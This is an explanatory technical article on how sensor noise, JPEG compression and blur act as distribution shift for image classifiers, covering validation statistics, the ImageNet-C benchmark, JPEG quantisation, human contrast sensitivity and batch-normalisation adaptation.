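# Image noise, compression and blur as distribution shift: why networks change their answers when people do not, and how to check that a new image lies in the tested domain

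## What a test result covers, and how an image can fall outside it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. Current classifiers are neural networks, and training adjusts their internal settings using a large collection of labelled pictures. Developers then run the network on labelled pictures they kept out of training, called validation data, and report the share of correct answers. (Researchers often use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably.) The score is evidence of how well the network handles pictures of the same sort. Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures used to train and test a network and those it is later used on, and a network can lose much of its accuracy as a result. Sensor noise, JPEG compression and blur are everyday causes, and they are easy to overlook because people usually see the same thing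 in the degraded picture as in the original.

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, photographed a water bottle twice with a Samsung Galaxy S10, about one second apart, without touching the phone. The two photographs look identical to the naked eye, but MobileNetV2, a compact network suited to phones, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Very few pixels differed by more than 5%, and the likely cause is the random noise that any sensor adds to an image.

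The same researchers saved a set of phone photographs as JPEG files at three quality settings. Accuracy was 54.0% at quality 100, 54.3% at 85 and 54.5% at 50, so it did not fall with heavier compression. But for 7.6% of the images, the network was right at one setting and clearly wrong at another. These changes did not lower overall accuracy because gains on some images cancelled losses on others.

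Far larger models than MobileNetV2, which dates from 2018, have the same weakness. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly brightened or darkened the pictures that accompany a set of physics questions, trying up to 15 versions of each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 9.6% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, since hosted models do not always give the same answer to the same input.

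### What a network computes

A colour picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The network's basic unit, the neuron, is a small calculation: it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight that training has fixed, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In one common version the result is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. The number a is the neuron's activation for that image. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs.

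An image's embedding is the list of activations, usually from a late layer, that a network uses to represent the whole image. In DINOv3, a family of vision networks from Meta, the smallest network has 12 layers and embeddings of 384 numbers, and the largest has 40 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers (*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026). Software that searches for similar pictures compares embeddings, on the assumption that images with embeddings close together are similar. This assumption can fail, as *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows with a picture and its JPEG copy at quality 50, whose embeddings are about as far apart as those of two dissimilar pictures.

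The final layer turns the embedding into one score per class, and most classifiers rescale these scores to add up to 100%. The class with the highest score is the network's answer, and that score is its confidence. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which this answer matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share on which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes.

Small changes in an image also change the network's confidence, which is itself an output. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, two neighbouring video frames that look the same received scores of 27% and 63% for "fox", so a program with a 50% threshold would find the fox in only one of them. Cidon and colleagues looked at the photographs on which a network was right with one phone and wrong with another. Its confidence had almost the same distribution for the wrong answers as for the right ones. It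 was mostly low in both cases, which suggests that these images lay close to a boundary between two answers, where a little noise was enough to change the result.

### What a validation score estimates

Suppose a source produces labelled images, such as a particular camera in a factory or a photo-sharing site in a particular decade. A user wants to know the probability that the network will make an error on the next image from that source. Developers can't compute this probability directly because nobody has all the images, so they estimate it by measuring the error rate on a finite sample.

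The size of the sample determines how far luck can have moved the estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. The paper concerns language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any test with right and wrong answers. If the measured accuracy is p and the sample holds n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, p(1 − p)/n is 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000, or 0.000009. Its square root is 0.003, which is 0.3 percentage points. The interval is therefore about plus or minus 0.6 points, from 89.4% to 90.6%.

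That interval is precise for images from the same source, but the formula assumes that the test items are a random sample of the population the score is meant to describe. Another million sharp daylight photographs would shrink the interval almost to nothing but add no evidence about grainy photographs taken at night. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Miller shows that when test questions come in related groups, the true standard error can be three times the naive one. Likewise, 10,000 video frames cut from a few hundred clips carry less information than 10,000 separate photographs.

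Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed how hard it is to stay within "the same source", even on purpose, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs for this research. The group collected 10,000 new test images from Flickr, the site that the original collectors had used, restricted them to a similar period and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although sampling error could account for only about one point. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers concluded that their new images were a little harder. Years of tuning to the old test images seemed a less likely explanation, because the ranking of networks hardly changed and the newer ones, which had had the most opportunity for such tuning, tended to lose slightly less.

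*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found a bias in how the replication had matched new images to old ones on how readily people accept them as examples of their class. After correction for this bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so the networks did better than the full drop suggested. A validation score is still not a general property of a network, since a selection effect that careful replicators had missed accounted for about eight points, compared with a sampling error of one point.

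Even the file format is part of the source. People can barely see differences between JPEG files above quality 70, yet *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that saving the test pictures at a different quality can change how a benchmark ranks models with similar scores.

The tested domain is the range of images for which validation data give evidence. It may differ from the operational design domain, which is the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, and from the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which the network is actually accurate enough.

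### New conditions and new objects

In statistical terms a source of labelled images is a probability distribution p(x, y), which gives the chance of meeting image x together with label y. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which images turn up and how often. The factor p(y | x) describes which label is correct for a given image. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x) between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". Sensor noise and compression also fit the definition, because grainy pictures become more frequent but the correct label for a grainy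 picture of a water bottle is still "water bottle".

Semantic shift occurs when new kinds of object appear. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a program whose only categories are dog and cat. Their formal definition includes any change in p(y | x), whereas *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) requires that the new labels be absent from the training data. The narrower definition is more useful for image recognition because it identifies cases where every answer available to the network is wrong. Under covariate shift, the right answer is still one of the network's categories, and a good enough network would find it.

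Both kinds of shift can occur at once, as in a blurred photograph of the fox, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes. The common term "out-of-distribution (OOD) image" covers both. It means an image unlike those drawn from the distribution behind the training and validation data. A program that detects unfamiliar objects may be of little use for detecting blur.

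The assumption that the label survives does not always hold. Enough noise will hide any object, and p(y | x) then changes as well, because a person can no longer name what is there. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificially degraded photographs, leaves out the strongest level of degradation because it often hides the object.

### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a degradation that nobody has aimed at a particular network, such as noise, blur or compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone has computed in order to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in mathematical form. Robustness to corruptions is an average: take the corruptions c in proportion to how often they occur in the world, and compute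 the expected probability that the network f is still right,

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum. It is the lowest accuracy that any perturbation δ smaller than some budget b can produce,

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

One can estimate an average by sampling, as with any validation score, provided the sample contains the right corruptions in the right proportions. Finding a minimum requires a search, and a search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that there are none.

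By 2016, researchers knew that engineered changes too small to see could alter a network's answer, but not whether such changes also arose without anyone engineering them. That year, Zheng and colleagues documented that ordinary compression, resizing and cropping produce them.

Some cases lie near the border between attack and corruption. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, replaced random pixel values with black or white, starting at 5% of them and adding 5% at a time until every label from Google's image-labelling service had changed. At 10% noise, the label for a photograph of a gazelle changed from "Gazelle" (91%) to "Ecosystem" (84%). A standard noise filter restored "Gazelle" at 91%. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, it took an average of 14.25% noise to change the labels, and a person could still easily recognise the animals and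 objects. The researchers call this an attack, and an attacker could use it to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. But the noise was random and they knew nothing about the network inside the service, so the damage itself is a corruption, which a faulty sensor or a bad transmission line could also produce.

### ImageNet-C

To compare networks on such damage, researchers needed a common set of damaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one in 2019 under the name ImageNet-C. They started from ImageNet, whose size *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives as 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for testing, in 1,000 classes. To the 50,000 validation images they applied 15 corruptions in four groups:

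- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five strengths, or severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set, totaling 3.75 million images. The labels are unchanged. The rules discourage training on these 15 corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles damage that is new to it. The images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noisy ones also contain a little compression, which matters when studying a single corruption in isolation.

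Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hardest dominate. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a fixed reference. Write E(s, c) for the network's top-1 error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = ( E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c) ) / ( A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c) )

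and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and lower is better. An mCE is a ratio and not an error rate, so it can exceed 100. These are some of the original results of Hendrycks and Dietterich, for networks trained only on clean images:

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE | CE, Gaussian noise | CE, defocus blur | CE, JPEG |
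|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80 | 75 | 77 |

On clean images, ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors as AlexNet. On corrupted images, it made about 77% as many on average. Much of the improvement on clean photographs therefore did not carry over to corrupted ones. A companion measure, the relative mCE, compares only the errors that corruption adds to each network's clean error. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was already more accurate on clean ones, and corruption reduced its accuracy at least as much as AlexNet's.

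ImageNet-C is still the usual benchmark, although its 15 corruptions leave out much of what real cameras and software do to a picture. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results on it for Meta's vision networks, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports mCE on ImageNet-C and on newer sets with further corruptions. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the practice of testing each degradation at five severities has also spread to object detection, which involves locating things in a picture.

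*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures. It divides the accuracy a model loses to a corruption by the accuracy it gains from having the picture at all, rather than comparing the model with AlexNet. A result of 100% means the model does no better with the damaged picture than with none. The results also show that severity levels rank the strength of a single corruption and do not compare different ones. On one of the two question sets, glass blur at its lowest setting lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a brightness change at its highest setting lowered it by 1.6.

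## What noise, JPEG compression and blur do to an image, and why people overlook it

Noise, blur and JPEG compression are all short calculations on the pixel grid. They are easiest to compare if we treat an image as a sum of wave patterns, which are light and dark stripes that each have their own spacing, direction and strength. The closer the stripes, the higher the pattern's spatial frequency. A pattern at 0.05 cycles per pixel repeats every 20 pixels, and one at 0.5 repeats every two, the finest spacing a pixel grid can hold. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry texture and the sharpness of edges.

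In photographs, contrast energy falls as spatial frequency rises, so fine detail is much weaker than coarse structure. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* reports this fall in a database of over 26,000 photographs of objects. Noise, JPEG compression and blur all degrade fine detail the most.

### Noise

The simplest model of noise adds a random number to every pixel:

y = x + n

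where x is the true value, y the recorded one, and n a draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each pixel gets its own draw, and σ is the same everywhere. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate this Gaussian noise with low light.

Shot noise arises because light arrives as separate photons. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies with a standard deviation of √N. For a bright pixel with N = 10,000, that is 100, or 1% of the signal, while for a dark pixel with N = 100 it is 10, or 10%. Shadows, short exposures and small sensors therefore give grainy pictures, and brightening a picture afterwards amplifies the grain as well as the signal. Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into extreme values, can come from bit errors.

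Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, but in a photograph fine texture is weaker than broad shapes, so the noise obscures the texture first. Averaging also reduces the noise. The mean of 64 independent noise values has a standard deviation of σ/8, so noise with σ = 16 (on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255) shifts the average of an 8×8 patch by only about 2 levels. Noise therefore affects anything that depends on differences between neighbouring pixels much more than anything that depends on patch averages.

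### Blur

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, an operation called convolution:

y(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v)

The sum runs over the offsets u and v, and the grid of weights k is the kernel. Its shape depends on the cause of the blur. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, and a moving camera spreads it into a streak. The standard approximation of blur is a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall off smoothly from the centre.

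Convolution does not change the frequency of a wave pattern, only its strength (and, with a lopsided kernel, its position). For a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation σ pixels, the share of a pattern's contrast that survives at frequency f is

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

With σ = 1 and f = 0.05, the exponent is −0.049 and 95% of the contrast remains. At f = 0.25, where the stripes repeat every four pixels, the exponent is −1.23 and 29% remains. At the highest frequency, f = 0.5, about 1% remains. With σ = 2, 82% of the contrast remains at f = 0.05 but less than 1% at f = 0.25.

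Noise adds high-frequency energy to an image, while blur removes it. A 1-pixel Gaussian blur cuts the standard deviation of independent pixel noise to about 28% of its original value. Cameras that smooth away grain reduce noise in the same way, but they add blur.

### JPEG, step by step

JPEG compression also works on spatial frequencies, but its effect depends on the picture. The standard, published by the international telecommunications body CCITT (1992), specifies the central steps, and common software adds the colour processing.

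The encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted sum, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and the colour channels record how far blue and red differ from it. By default, common software then stores only one value per 2×2 square of pixels in each colour channel. Four pixels then need 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 numbers instead of 12, so this step halves the count before the main compression steps begin.

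Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 to centre them on zero, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(x, y) is the value at column x and row y of the block, the sum runs over all 64 positions, u and v go from 0 to 7, and C is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. The transform produces 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern. F(0, 0) is eight times the block's average. F(7, 7) gives the strength of the finest pattern, which resembles a tiny checkerboard. This step loses no information, because the inverse transform would recover the block.

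The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by its own step size, taken from a quantisation table, and rounds to the nearest whole number:

q(u, v) = round( F(u, v) / Q(u, v) )

A lossless code then packs the whole numbers, many of which are zero, into a small file. To rebuild the picture, the decoder multiplies each whole number by its step, inverts the transform and adds 128 back.

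CCITT doesn't require a particular table and gives two only as examples, but much software uses them and scales them with a quality setting from 1 to 100. In *jcparam.c*, a source file of the widely used library libjpeg-turbo, Lane, Vollbeding and colleagues convert a quality of 50 or more into a percentage, 200 − 2 × quality, and multiply every step in the table by it. Quality 50 leaves the steps unchanged, quality 75 (the library's default) halves them, and quality 90 reduces them to a fifth. The next table shows what happens to a brightness coefficient of 40 in three cells of the 8×8 grid.

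| Cell | Quality 50 | Quality 75 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest horizontal pattern | step 11, returns as 44 | step 6, returns as 42 | step 2, returns as 40 |
| Medium detail, F(3, 3) | step 29, returns as 29 | step 15, returns as 45 | step 6, returns as 42 |
| Finest detail, F(7, 7) | step 99, returns as 0 | step 50, returns as 50 | step 20, returns as 40 |

In the finest cell at quality 50, 40/99 is 0.40, which rounds to 0, and the pattern vanishes. At quality 90, 40/20 is exactly 2, and the decoder recovers 2 × 20 = 40. Quality 75 makes the pattern a quarter stronger. JPEG therefore does more than blur an image, because it deletes weak fine patterns and can make others stronger or weaker.

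The deleted pattern is sizeable in pixel values. A coefficient of 40 in the finest cell changes the block's pixels by a root mean square of 5 brightness levels, and by nearly 10 where the pattern is strongest.

JPEG discards more colour detail than brightness detail. In the example table for the colour channels, 51 of the 64 quantisation steps are 99, and JPEG applies them to channels whose resolution it has already halved in each direction.

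### Block edges and ringing

The encoder rounds each block separately, so the joins between blocks can show in smooth areas. For example, a sky might brighten by a quarter of a level per pixel, or 2 levels across a block. At quality 50, the coefficient for this slope is about 5, less than half its step of 11, so it rounds to zero. The encoder keeps the block's average to the nearest 2 levels, because the coefficient for the average is eight times its value and has a step of 16. The decoded sky is a series of flat bands eight pixels wide, each 2 levels brighter than the last. A program that measures differences between neighbouring pixels will now detect an edge at every join and no slope in between.

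Ringing is a pattern of faint echoes beside sharp edges. JPEG stores an edge as a sum of waves, whose ripples cancel on either side of the edge only if each wave has the right strength. Rounding deletes some waves and alters others, so some ripples remain. They can spread across the whole block but not beyond it. Ringing is worst in printed text on a white page, where there is nothing around the sharp edges to hide the echoes.

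### Why people miss the loss

Vision scientists measure what people can see by lowering the contrast of a striped pattern until an observer can only just detect it against a plain background. *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* defines contrast sensitivity as the reciprocal of that threshold, so a person who needs 1% contrast has a sensitivity of 100. The pattern's frequency is measured in cycles per degree of visual angle because visibility depends on how large the stripes appear to the eye.

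*castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) fits a single model of human contrast sensitivity to measurements from 18 studies. Sensitivity to brightness patterns falls at high spatial frequencies, roughly exponentially above about 10 cycles per degree. Sensitivity to patterns that differ only in colour is greatest for coarse patterns and drops as they get finer, which is why JPEG can store colour at reduced resolution with little visible effect.

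On a screen with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, one degree covers about 42 pixels. A pattern at 0.25 cycles per pixel then reaches the eye at about 10 cycles per degree, and one at 0.05 cycles per pixel at about 2. The 1-pixel blur from the earlier example removes 71% of the contrast of the finer pattern, which people see less well, but only 5% of the contrast of the coarser one. Stepping back makes every pattern finer to the eye and hides more of the damage, while zooming in makes the damage easier to see. Viewing distance and zoom don't affect a network, because it receives the same pixel values however the image is displayed.

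JPEG's designers used these limits deliberately. CCITT bases its example tables on "psychovisual thresholding", which measures which errors people can detect, and reports that halving the steps usually makes the picture "nearly indistinguishable" from the original. libjpeg-turbo uses the halved tables at its default quality.

Andrew Watson, a vision scientist at NASA, makes the reasoning explicit in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*. Rounding can move a coefficient by at most half a step, so if t is the smallest coefficient that people can see for a given pattern, a step of 2t keeps every rounding error at or below t. Patterns that people see poorly therefore get large steps and lose the most. *Perceptual Optimization of DCT Color Quantization Matrices* (Watson, 1994) extended this kind of design to the colour channels.

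Thresholds measured on a plain background understate how much people miss in a real picture, because the picture itself hides errors. One reason is brightness. In Watson's model the threshold grows with the brightness of the block raised to the power 0.649, so a block twice as bright as average hides errors about 57% larger. The other is texture, which vision scientists call contrast masking. If a block already contains a pattern with coefficient c, the threshold for an error in that same pattern rises from t to

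m = max( t, |c|^w · t^(1 − w) )

with w typically about 0.7. Suppose t is 10. On a plain wall, where c is near 0, an error of 50 is five times the threshold and easy to see. In grass or fur with a coefficient of 160, the threshold rises to about 70, and the same error falls below it.

Experiments support the direction of this effect. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target when the masking pattern had 40% contrast than when it had 15%. Masking also depends on how closely the pattern resembles the target. In *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision*, Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) list the effects of the surrounding pattern's energy, frequency and orientation among the basic properties of early human vision. In *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*,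 observers tried to spot a small distorted patch six degrees away from where they were looking, and their success depended on what the picture showed there. The same amount of noise or compression can therefore be invisible in a hedge and obvious in the sky above it.

Errors can also add up, so a quantization table that keeps each one invisible on its own can still visibly damage the picture. Watson combines errors by raising each to a power, summing, and taking the corresponding root. The power measured in experiments is between 3 and 4. With a power of 4, a hundred errors, each at half its visibility threshold, combine to about 1.6 times the threshold.

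A third explanation, which applies even when people see the damage, is that they can recognise objects from coarse structure. This is plausible because patch averages survive noise, low frequencies survive blur, and JPEG uses some of its smallest quantisation steps for coarse patterns. Picking a photograph out of a page of thumbnails requires the same ability. Hendrycks and Dietterich state as a premise that blur, pixelation and even new combinations of corruptions do not confuse people, but they did not test this. Contrast sensitivity and masking do not establish it either, because they concern whether a person can detect a change, not whether the person can still name the object.

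### Unseen, disregarded and misleading changes

Statements that a degraded image "looks the same to people" run together three situations that call for different evidence.

Some changes are invisible, meaning that an observer who compares the two pictures side by side under stated viewing conditions can do no better than guess which is which. This is true of the two photographs of a water bottle that Cidon and colleagues took a second apart, and usually of pictures compressed with CCITT's halved table. The claim holds only for those conditions, and a viewer who enlarges the picture fourfold may see the difference at once.

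Other changes are easy to see, but people disregard them. Hosseini and colleagues scattered black and white specks over photographs of animals, and the specks were obvious, but the animals were still easy to recognise. Much of ImageNet-C also consists of such changes. To show that people disregard a change, researchers have to ask them what the picture shows, because a detection threshold only measures whether they can see the change.

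Some changes also alter what people conclude. Heavy blur can make two species of sparrow look identical or make an 8 on a number plate look like a 3. The effect depends on the task as well as the damage, because blur that hides the species still leaves an obvious bird. If people who see only the degraded image no longer agree with its label, a network's error on it is weak evidence that networks and people differ, because the information needed to answer correctly may be gone.

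The same σ or quality setting may be invisible in one picture and misleading in another. Researchers can't tell which from pixel arithmetic, so they either test human observers or use a stand-in such as the visual-change score, which runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for a total loss of visual information.

### JPEG tables designed for networks

A table designed around human vision may not suit networks, because they may rely on different information than people do. Researchers have looked for a contrast sensitivity curve inside networks trained on tasks such as removing noise and recognising objects. According to Ashraf and colleagues, the results correlate with human data but can't predict human sensitivity accurately. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared three models of vision on ten properties of human sight. A model built from classical vision science and fitted to human observers matched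 best, ahead of two networks, one trained to rate image quality and the other to divide pictures into regions.

A more practical test is to let a network choose the quantisation table. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026), in *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, took trained networks, froze their weights, and adjusted only the 128 steps of the two JPEG tables. The quantity to minimise was

network error + λ × file size

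where λ sets how much a smaller file is worth. Standard training methods need to know how the error responds to a tiny change in each step, and rounding gives no usable answer, since its output stays constant and then jumps. The researchers therefore replaced rounding during training with a smooth average over nearby values, and estimated file size from how unpredictable the rounded coefficients were. The finished tables also work with ordinary rounding in conventional JPEG software, with almost identical results.

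The next table compares the standard JPEG tables with the learned ones at nearly equal file size, measured in bits per pixel. The bird collection is CUB-200-2011, where the task is to identify the species. Swin-T is a transformer, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Network | Images | Bits per pixel, standard / learned | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
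| MobileNetV2 | birds | 0.25 / 0.24 | 40.85 | 52.45 |
| ResNet18 | birds | 0.22 / 0.21 | 34.92 | 45.96 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 2.02 / 2.00 | 69.54 | 70.42 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | ImageNet | 1.86 / 1.88 | 78.16 | 79.54 |
| Swin-T | ImageNet | 1.99 / 1.96 | 75.61 | 77.82 |

Learned tables raise accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points on heavily compressed bird photos and by about 1 to 2 points on ImageNet pictures. The ImageNet files are about eight times larger, so this difference doesn't show that bird recognition depends more on fine detail. Learned tables also let ResNet18 reach nearly the same accuracy on smaller bird files, with 55.25% at 1.74 bits per pixel compared with 55.23% at 8.74 for the standard tables.

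Compared with the standard tables at the same file size, the tables learned for the birds generally have smaller steps at high frequencies and larger steps at low ones. The networks did better when JPEG used more bits for fine detail, which people see poorly, and fewer for the coarse patterns that the standard tables preserve. This pattern is unlikely to be specific to one network, because tables learned for one usually beat standard JPEG on another, and a single pair learned for three networks at once did about as well as tables learned for each separately.

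Tables learned for MobileNetV2 on ImageNet also beat the standard ones on an ordinary measure of image distortion, which complicates this reading. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues conclude that the pictures look better to people too. Part of the gain may then come from replacing a general-purpose example table from 1992 with one fitted to the data. But such measures usually compare pixel values without accounting for what people can see, so a better score does not establish that the pictures look better. An experiment with human viewers would settle the point, but they report none.

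Ye (2025), in *JPEG Compliant Compression for Both Human and Machine, A Report*, separates pixel error from the network's needs more directly. The method minimises a weighted sum of squared errors over the 64 coefficients,

Σ (1 + λSᵢ) · (error in coefficient i)²

where Sᵢ measures how strongly the network's training error reacts to coefficient i. Setting λ to 0 leaves plain pixel error, and a larger λ favours the network. With the network term included, accuracy for AlexNet rose by 0.81 percentage points over standard JPEG at 0.61 bits per pixel. With λ at 0, the method is very good at keeping pixels close to the original for a given file size, yet in most cases the networks were less accurate than with standard JPEG. Fidelity to the original pixels was therefore not what these networks needed most. Ye tested only AlexNet and VGG-16, both more than a decade old, but the 2026 results extend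 the advantage of network-specific tables to ConvNeXt and Swin-T.

The accuracies in the 2026 comparison probably overstate how much JPEG harms everyday photographs. Zheng, Salamah and colleagues shrank each picture to the network's 224×224-pixel input size before compressing it, so the network received every block edge and ripple at full size. A phone compresses the picture at full resolution, and software shrinks it afterwards. If the original is 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel that reaches the network covers about 18 original pixels in each direction, more than two JPEG blocks, so careful shrinking averages out much of the damage.

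## How a small pixel change alters neuron activations

A neuron in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of pixels. Suppose each pixel carries independent noise n with standard deviation s. The noise then changes the sum by

w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ

The variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of this change is

s × ‖w‖, with ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

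where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. What the patch shows makes no difference.

A detail filter (−1, 2, −1) compares a pixel with its two neighbours and has length √6, or about 2.45. An averaging filter (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) covers the same three pixels and has length 0.58. With s = 10, noise typically changes the detail filter's output by 24.5 and the averaging filter's by 5.8. On a flat patch of brightness 120, the averaging filter still returns roughly 120. The detail filter should return 0, but typical noise gives it the same response as an edge with a step of about 25 levels.

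The neuron then applies max(0, ·), a function known as rectification or ReLU. Negative sums become zero and positive ones pass through, so noise that averaged zero no longer does. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ, the mean after rectification is

τ / √(2π) ≈ 0.40 τ

With τ = 24.5, that is 9.8. Later layers therefore receive a signal for fine detail from a patch that contains none.

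Averaging cannot remove this signal. The mean of 64 independent noisy sums is 0 ± 3.1 before rectification and 9.8 ± 1.8 after it. The rise depends on the neuron's constant b. With b = −50, most sums stay below zero, so the mean activation is only about 0.2.

Blur has the opposite effect. A bright line one pixel wide and 100 levels above its background gives the detail filter a sum of 200. After a 1-pixel Gaussian blur, the centre of the line is about 40 levels above the background and its neighbours are about 24 above, so the sum drops to 31. The activation of a neuron with b = −50 falls from 150 to zero. The averaging filter's output barely changes, from 33 above the background to 29. JPEG compression can have both effects in one picture, because it deletes weak fine patterns and adds edges where blocks meet.

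### Normalisation with stored statistics

Many convolutional networks rescale activations between layers by batch normalisation:

y = γ (a − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a filter's output, which the network stores during training, while γ and β are learned constants. If σ is 10, a rise of 9.8 shifts the filter's whole output map by 0.98 standard deviations. In ResNet-50, normalisation comes before rectification, so the next layer's weights rescale the rise before it is normalised. If blur instead halves the standard deviation of a filter's output, the stored σ is twice the actual value, and the differences that reach the next layer are half their usual size.

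Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested how much of the lost accuracy comes from this mismatch. They left the weights alone and replaced each stored mean with a blend,

μ = N/(N + n) · μ(training) + n/(N + n) · μ(new)

where μ(new) comes from n unlabelled corrupted images, and the training value counts as if it came from N images. The variance follows the same formula. With batches of eight images that shared a corruption and severity, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.6%. With all 50,000 images it reached 50.7%. Even a single image lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, as long as the training values stayed in the blend. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reported the same kind of improvement independently.

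Rescaling could not help if corruption had destroyed the features that the network uses, so many of them must survive. Schneider and colleagues also attribute most of the lost accuracy to shifts in mean and variance, but their figures give less support for that claim. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so rescaling recovers 11.5 of roughly 37 lost points, less than a third.

The correction also needs images that share a corruption. When the researchers shuffled all corruptions and severities together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The correction did not help two networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. One stayed at an mCE of about 52, and the other got slightly worse. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that methods which adapt a network during use can fail when corruptions are mixed, batches are small or some classes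 dominate, and it identifies batch normalisation as a main cause. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a batch size of 200 is common in such work and calls reliance on batch size unrealistic.

Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes the mean and spread from each image's own activations, so it has no stored values that could be wrong for a new image. Group normalisation works similarly on groups of filters. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4, better than batch normalisation with stored values (76.7) but worse than with corrected values (62.2). They conclude that the activations shift in both kinds of network, and that batch normalisation makes the shift easier to correct.

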